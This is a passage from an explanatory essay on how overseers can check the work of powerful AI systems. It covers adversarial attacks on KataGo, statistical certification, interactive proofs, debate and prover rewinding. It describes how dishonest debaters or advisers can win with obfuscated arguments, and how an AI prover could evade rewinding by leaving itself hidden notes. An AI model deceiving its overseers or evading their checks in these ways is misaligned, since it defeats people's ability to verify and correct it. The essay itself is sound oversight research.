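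Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the second defence, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network at the time combined information mainly from small neighbourhoods of the board, and some people blamed this for the weakness. The table shows how new attackers did against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary.

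| Defence | Visits per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

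All of these attackers used looped groups, in forms that people find similar. Another attacker found a different weakness, where KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

The defences increased the compute needed for attacks. After the nine rounds, one new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. They think training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, but nobody knows how much variety would be needed.

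Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is unsolved because there are too many unusual cases to cover with examples. KataGo has since moved to transformer networks, and AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost 78% of its games to an attacker, so using transformers alone probably does not remove the weakness.

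### What a good record can establish

KataGo had an excellent record. Professionals and amateurs had used it since 2019 to practise and analyse games, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness. An overseer who relied on that record would have confidently accepted KataGo's moves.

A program's record shows only how often it has failed in the situations it has faced. Suppose one ordinary game in 10,000 reaches a position that the program badly misjudges. An overseer who watches 1,000 games has about a 90% chance of never seeing the fault. But an opponent who knows how to reach such positions could do so in almost every game, which would raise the failure rate from 0.01% to nearly 100% without any change in the program.

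Ratings don't show this weakness because they place all players on a single scale. By that scale, the attacker should have no chance against KataGo, since KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. The attacker still wins because it can reach positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly, which is its only skill.

A search can create a milder form of this problem without any opponent. Suppose 100 moves are equally good, and the program's estimate of each move's win rate is typically off by five percentage points in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 100 estimates will be about 12.5 points too high on average. The program reports an overly optimistic score because it plays the move with the highest estimate.

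### Testing a candidate after the search

An incomplete search can still produce an exact certificate if it finds a small enough proof. When a chess engine finds a forced mate in four, it can list a winning move for every possible reply, as in the eight-turn game. That list proves the win regardless of how many other lines the engine skipped.

For larger problems, an overseer can test the proposed action on new cases. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, proved a theorem that shows how to do this without the bias that selection causes. They study how neural networks compute, for example whether some small set of a language model's components is enough to determine its answer. But the theorem only needs candidates that pass or fail independent tests, so it can apply to actions too. A simplified version works as follows:

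1. The overseer chooses a success rate that the action must exceed, say 90%, and an acceptable chance of a false approval, say 5%.
2. Any search proposes candidates one at a time. It may use everything known so far, but must not see the cases that later tests will use.
3. Each candidate starts with an evidence score of 1, and only tests made after the proposal count. A pass multiplies the score by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and a failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5.
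4. The overseer approves the j-th candidate if its score reaches 20 × j × (j + 1).

If a candidate's true success rate is exactly 90%, each test multiplies its score by 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 on average, and by less if the rate is lower. A score that does not grow on average has at most a 1/K chance of ever reaching K. The chance of wrong approval is therefore at most 1/40 for the first candidate, 1/120 for the second, 1/240 for the third, and so on. These chances add up to at most 5%, however many candidates the search proposes.

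The bar rises with each proposal, but the number of tests needed to clear it rises slowly:

| Candidate's place in the order | Score needed | Passes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40 | 69 |
| 100th | 202,000 | 226 |
| 1,000,000th | 20 trillion | 567 |

Halving the gap between a candidate's success rate and the required rate roughly quadruples the number of tests needed to check it. The number of candidates that the search never proposed does not affect how many tests are needed. Tests of candidates that fail add to the total.

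(The original theorem adds up the evidence for all the candidates, which shows that at least one of them is good enough. An overseer who has to act needs to know which one, so the version here requires a single candidate to reach the bar alone.)

He and colleagues tried the method on 223 claims that some small set of components in a language model is enough. It certified 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 tests for each, though there were up to 10²⁶ possible sets. They also tried the usual practice of testing every candidate on the same 100 prompts and taking the best result. When even the best candidate was really half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice still approved a candidate 38% of the time.

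### Which claims about actions fit

The method suits claims that an action succeeds often enough in a given kind of situation, such as "this program beats that opponent in more than 90% of games." It also suits the claim "deliveries under this plan arrive on time on more than 90% of days," if the test days are independent and resemble the days on which the company will use the plan.

Random tests cannot establish that a move wins against every reply. In the eight-turn game, a plan with a single refutation succeeds in 99.99% of random tests, so the overseer could correctly certify a success rate above 99.9% for a move that loses. A certificate for KataGo's results against ordinary players could likewise be valid, but it would not cover the attacker, which produces positions that ordinary players almost never produce.

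"No better action exists" fails for another reason. The overseer has to test every alternative, and He and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed is the sum of the numbers needed for each one. In their language models, ruling out every individual component of the relevant kind took about 1,000 tests, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. For the delivery route through 20 cities, testing each alternative once would take about 1,900 years at a million tests a second, and one test is rarely enough. Alternatives that are almost as good as the chosen action need the most tests. If an alternative is exactly as good, no number of tests can rule out that it is slightly better.

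## Interactive proofs and debate for computations too large to read

Random tests can miss a losing move because its only refutation may lie in one line out of 10,000. An interactive proof avoids this problem by making a powerful but untrusted prover restate its claim in a form where an error anywhere changes almost every part. A weaker verifier can then expose the error with a few random questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai did so independently the same year.

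### One round of the sum-check protocol

The condition "z is true, and so is at least one of x and y" holds for three of the eight ways to set x, y and z to true or false. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial (x + y − xy)z equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so adding up its values over all eight settings gives 3. To keep the numbers small, both parties replace every result with its remainder after division by 101.

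Suppose the prover falsely claims that the total is 4. The first round goes as follows:

1. The verifier asks for the total as a formula in x, with y and z already summed. The correct formula is x + 1, which gives 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, or 3 altogether.
2. The prover cannot send x + 1, because the verifier would add the two values and get 3. It has to send a formula whose values add up to 4, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
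3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and puts it in place of x. The prover's formula gives 75. The correct one gives 38.

The verifier doesn't know about the 38, but the prover now has to defend a false claim about a smaller sum. Both formulas are straight lines, and two different lines meet at most once, so at most one of the 101 possible choices (here, 0) would have made the prover's new claim true. The second round does the same for y and the third for z. The verifier then puts the three random numbers into (x + y − xy)z and compares the result with the prover's last claim. The probability that it accepts a false total is at most 3 in 101.

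The method depends on numbers like 37, even though they mean nothing as values for "true or false". Changing the polynomial's value at just one of the eight original settings changes it at about 97% of the points the verifier might pick.

With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds. If the parties replace the prime 101 with one near 10¹⁸, a false total for a polynomial of this kind has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ of going undetected. A total of zero means that no setting satisfies the condition, so the prover can also show that something does not exist, a kind of claim that generally has no short certificate. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published the method in 1990.

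### From sums to whole searches

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. These problems include games with a modest number of turns, where a claim alternates between "some move" and "every reply". To check that every reply fails, the protocol multiplies values, and it uses extra rounds to keep the polynomials from growing. In principle, a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier that a move wins.

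The prover in Shamir's protocol may have to do far more work than the search itself. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a more practical method for delegated computation, where someone gives a job to a powerful machine and wants to check the answer with little computation. The method treats the job as layers of simple operations. Sum-check reduces the claim about the output to a claim about the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer down to the input, which the verifier can read. The prover's work is polynomial in the size of the original job, and later versions reduced it to a fixed multiple of that size. The verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of layers.

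An exhaustive game search suits this method because the computation is wide but shallow. The eight-turn game has 100 million lines, but combining their results takes only a few dozen layers. If the rules are simple, the verifier would need perhaps a thousand short exchanges and would not have to read the table of winning moves.

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who chose the questions. Someone who sees the transcript later cannot tell whether the prover knew them in advance. Succinct cryptographic proofs remove this limitation. They use a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali developed the basic method in the early 1990s:

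1. The prover writes a long proof in a code that spreads any error throughout it.
2. It hashes each part, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash remains, and publishes that one.
3. The final hash determines which parts to inspect, taking over the verifier's role of choosing at random.
4. The prover publishes those parts, along with the hashes that connect them to the final one. With a billion parts, each connection takes about 30 hashes.

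The result is a small file that anyone can check at any time. But its soundness depends on the assumption that nobody can find two pieces of data with the same hash. A cheating prover can also retry in private until the hash picks parts that don't reveal the cheating, so designers have to make each attempt extremely unlikely to succeed. Guan and colleagues add that some of these proofs rest on stronger assumptions, which AI is now challenging. They cite an October 2026 preprint with a faster algorithm for an elliptic curve problem that much cryptography relies on. The algorithm works only if the AI results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis are correct, and Guan and colleagues describe those results as still under review.

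### Debate on a game tree

The verifier needs far less mathematics if a second powerful system argues the other side. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems give answers and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true, useful information.

In the eight-turn game, suppose Alice says that move 7 wins and Bob says it doesn't. Alice plays the side she says will win, and Bob plays against her. The judge follows one line of eight moves and needs to know only the rules. If the move wins and Alice knows the plan, she wins whatever Bob replies. If it doesn't and Bob knows the refutation, he wins. The full reason for the answer is the whole game tree, but a single path through it is evidence about the whole tree when two strong opponents choose the moves.

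Debaters can also narrow down a disagreement about a long calculation. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is how many prime numbers lie in some range. Suppose Alice says that there are 19 from 1 to 64, when there are 18. At each step she has to give a count for each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Correct count |
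|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 49–50 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up and, at the end, that 49 is 7 × 7. For a range up to a billion, 30 steps are enough. Debaters can split the run of a computer program in the same way until they narrow their disagreement to a single step, if the program doesn't use random numbers. With perfect debaters, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE.

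In a small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them.

All of this assumes that one debater tells the truth and can find the flaw in the other's case. Irving and colleagues state the assumption as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where it holds. It would have failed for the looped groups in Go, because two copies of KataGo would both have misjudged the position and neither would have known how to refute the other's mistake. A debater's failure to refute a move therefore doesn't show that the move is sound.

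The original theory also assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed this assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocols, the honest debater can win within a stated running time, whatever the other debater does. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

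### Flaws that neither side can find

Debaters who explore only part of a long argument may be unable to locate its flaw, which gives a liar another way to win. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that when people debated physics questions under such rules, the dishonest side could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

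The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows one of these claims is false, but always picking the false one would amount to finding the factors. Any part of the argument that the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

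The same thing can happen in a game. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The game cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere, then follow that strategy and win. Both players can't win, so the first player must have a winning strategy instead. This short proof works on a board of any size, but it doesn't show which moves win. If Alice claims that the second player wins on a large board, Bob can be certain that she is wrong and still lose to her when he plays first.

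Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about physics were often long and fragile too, so judges could not dismiss every argument of this kind. Two honest arguments contained about 30 claims each when they were less than half worked out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim for the honest side to win. They concluded that an overseer could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for flaws at random or if it would stay correct unless it contained many flaws.

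Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, answer part of this problem. (An earlier version appeared in 2025, but its main theorem had an error, which three new co-authors found and fixed.) Bob no longer has to locate the flaw:

1. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each of them is true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She then divides that claim in turn.
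4. At the end, the judge settles one small claim. Alice earns points when she correctly predicts how Bob's estimates will conflict with each other or with the judge's verdict.

Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point, so she gains very little. The theorem shows that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can limit any dishonest Alice to a small gain, as long as she divides each claim into only a few parts.

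An honest Alice needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose Alice argues that most of 1,200 studies find that a drug works, and 800 do. If 200 of those 800, or 25%, turned out not to, there would be no majority, so ρ is about 4. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she can lose while telling the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones.

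The proof of a winning move is among the least stable arguments. Alice's move wins only if all ten of the opponent's replies lose. If exactly one reply refutes the move, and each is equally likely to be that reply, each of the ten smaller claims has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong. So ρ is 10, the maximum for ten claims. With four such steps in the eight-turn game, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/100,000. To hold a lying Alice's average reward below that, Bob would need more than 10²¹ steps by the theorem's formula, ignoring constant factors, while checking the whole plan takes only 10,000 lines of play.

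### Weak players and lying advisers

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) suggested giving a chess player a much stronger AI adviser that might secretly want the player to lose. They expected honest advisers to struggle too, because the best move can look strange and a dishonest adviser can say anything that an honest one can.

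Users of the online forum LessWrong tried a similar idea with human advisers in November 2023. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player rated very roughly 800 to 900 faced a computer that the organiser estimated at 1200 to 1300. Three advisers rated about 1500 to 1600 discussed each move with the player, and two of them were trying to make the player lose.

The player won, but thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser. At move 21 the honest adviser recommended moving the queen to d5. The same liar also thought this was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and the player chose another move. Computer analysis later showed that the queen could have been trapped. Near the end, the honest adviser proposed a sacrifice that he believed led to a simple win, but everyone found it suspicious and the player declined. The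 player had focused more on judging the moves than on the advisers' motives, which worked better than trying to identify the liars.

In the second game, a newcomer to chess had three advisers who were much stronger than the first group, and two of them were again liars. Short of time, the player captured a rook on a liar's advice, although the honest adviser called the move a horrible blunder. The player soon lost, having known that one adviser was lying but not that two were.

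The organiser never arranged a third game, and we can learn little from two games about how often people can pick out good advice, but they do show how much the format matters. These advisers could only argue about a move. In a debate on the game tree, the honest adviser would have played the reply to the capture on a second board and shown the player what happened next. When the gap in skill is as wide as it was in the second game, the player could follow such a demonstration more easily than a dispute about strategy.

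### When correctness depends on human judgement

At the end of sum-check, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at numbers such as 37. The verifier can do this when someone has written down the exact condition being checked. A lawyer can say whether a contract clause is acceptable, but nobody has a polynomial that extends the lawyer's judgement to such numbers.

Complexity theorists call a black box that answers questions in this way an oracle. A proof system relativises if it works with any oracle. Debate relativises because the debaters can narrow their dispute to one clause and ask the lawyer about it. The protocol behind IP = PSPACE does not relativise.

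No single-prover method can work for every computation that uses an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why, drawing on a 2025 proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan. If the result depends on every oracle answer, and the answers follow no pattern, the verifier has to check them all. One example is a contract that is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its clauses are.

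Chen and colleagues found two exceptions. The first is a robust computation, whose result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The verifier then needs on the order of 1/ε questions, or more if later questions depend on earlier answers. The second is an oracle that is itself a low-degree polynomial, and then one question is enough. Any database can be turned into such a polynomial, but calculating one of the polynomial's values generally means reading the whole database, so the verifier needs someone trustworthy to do the calculation.

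They suggest making human judgements more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless answers, but it doesn't help with the contract. If five people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, changing three of the 5,000 answers is enough to reverse the result. That is 0.06% of the answers, compared with 0.1% when one person judges each clause.

### Rewinding the prover

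A verifier who controls the computer on which an AI runs can save the AI's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The AI answers each question without any memory of the others. Barnes and Christiano had already used something similar in their debates, where a debater could question a saved copy of the opponent that didn't know how the debate had continued. Guan and colleagues built a proof system with a single prover on this idea:

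1. The prover works out the oracle's answer to every question in the computation. It encodes these answers and all the intermediate results so that an error in the calculation spreads.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state at this point.
3. The verifier asks for one small part of the encoded record, restores the saved state and asks for another. Because the prover cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions, it has to behave as if it had fixed the record in advance.
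4. The verifier checks that the parts fit together and lead to the claimed result. It then picks some of the recorded answers at random and puts the same questions to the oracle.

If the computation is robust and the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. If ε is 31%, the chance that 76 random questions miss every wrong answer is less than one in a trillion.

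The experiment reused the task from the first debate paper. The oracle was a program that guesses a digit from six pixels, and the computation ran it on many random sets of pixels from one image and took a majority vote of the guesses. The researchers increased the number of sets from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million. The verifier needed a median of about 76 questions at every size. At the largest size it took 1.9 milliseconds, about an eighth of the time needed to run the vote directly. The prover took 0.9 seconds, about 60 times as long as the direct computation.

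The result shows that the protocol runs, but the task was easy. The researchers kept only images with a vote clear enough to be robust. They also note that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many sets of pixels. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does more with the answers than count them, which the experiment didn't test.

Rewinding also fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the verifier does not restore. For example, an AI with internet access might leave itself a message about earlier questions. Saving and restoring a large model's state also takes time, which the analysis does not count.

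### Human verifiers who make mistakes

These protocols assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a human verifier who sometimes makes mistakes. In its main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks requirements chosen at random from a complete list. Each passed check adds evidence, one failed check ends the review, and the organiser accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance.

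If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them, a random check finds the conflict one time in 100. To keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, the organiser needs 299 random checks to pass in a row, so it would be quicker to check all 100 requirements once. Long reviews also make the organiser more likely to reject a good schedule by mistake. If the organiser makes one mistake in every 1,000 checks, a good schedule is guaranteed only a 74% chance of being accepted. With one mistake in every 100, the guaranteed chance falls to about 5%.

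Small checks work much better when each is likely to catch an error. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds devised such a check for the product of two large tables of numbers (matrices). The verifier multiplies the tables by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results, which takes much less arithmetic than redoing the full multiplication. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it passes all five of five tests with a probability of at most 1 in 32. Zhang and colleagues show that a person who can put in only limited effort may be reliable enough for five such tests but not for the full multiplication. They assumed the figures for human effort, and their simulations used a second language model as the verifier, so nobody has tested this with people.

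### Applying the protocols to a winning move

The vote over sets of pixels was robust because about 31% of the answers had to change to reverse the result. In the eight-turn game, changing a single line can be enough to turn a winning plan into a losing one, and having many winning plans helps only a little. Suppose the first player wins all 100 million lines. The opponent needs only one good reply at each of its turns to reverse the result, and a strategy of that kind covers 10,000 lines. Changing those lines, 0.01% of the total, makes the first player lose. So ε is always below 0.01%, and the verifier needs to ask on the order of 10,000 questions or more, which is at least as much work as checking the table of winning moves.

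Robustness matters only if the result of a line comes from a black box. In chess, Go or the eight-turn game, the rules determine the result, and the prover can include them in the proof. Rewinding then works without robustness, as do sum-check and succinct proofs. In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues applied rewinding to a calculation with no oracle. Their prover ran about twice as fast as the one in Flock, a leading succinct proof system, because theirs didn't have to hash the whole proof.

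The prover also only has to prove that it has a table of winning moves that passes the check, not that it searched honestly. In the eight-turn game, the extra work then applies to the 10,000 lines in the plan rather than the 100 million in the search.

| Method | Overseer's work | What the overseer relies on | Work for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of winning moves | 10,000 lines | A correct checker | The search |
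| Interactive proof of the search | Perhaps a thousand exchanges | Questions the prover cannot predict | Several times the search |
| Succinct proof of the table | One small file | Secure hash functions | The search, plus a proof about 10,000 lines |
| Rewinding | Short exchanges | Full control of the prover's memory | The same, with a cheaper proof |
| Debate | One line of eight moves | A truthful debater who can find any refutation | A search by each debater |

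The first four methods also depend on a correct statement of the rules, and the three that use proofs depend on a correct verifier program. Debate needs only a judge who can tell who won a finished game.

In larger games, the limit is how much computation the prover needs. Checking all the seven-piece chess tables would take one computer about 16 months. If proving that the tables pass took 60 times as much computation, as in the pixel experiment, that computer would need 80 years, or a thousand such computers would need about a month. The ratio for chess could be higher, but a large company could probably afford the work, and an overseer could then check the result without storing 18 terabytes of tables. A plan for a game with 40 turns and ten moves at each has 10²⁰ lines, and no prover could cover them unless many led to the same positions. KataGo could not begin such a proof for a typical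 opening move on the full Go board, because its search never produces a complete plan.
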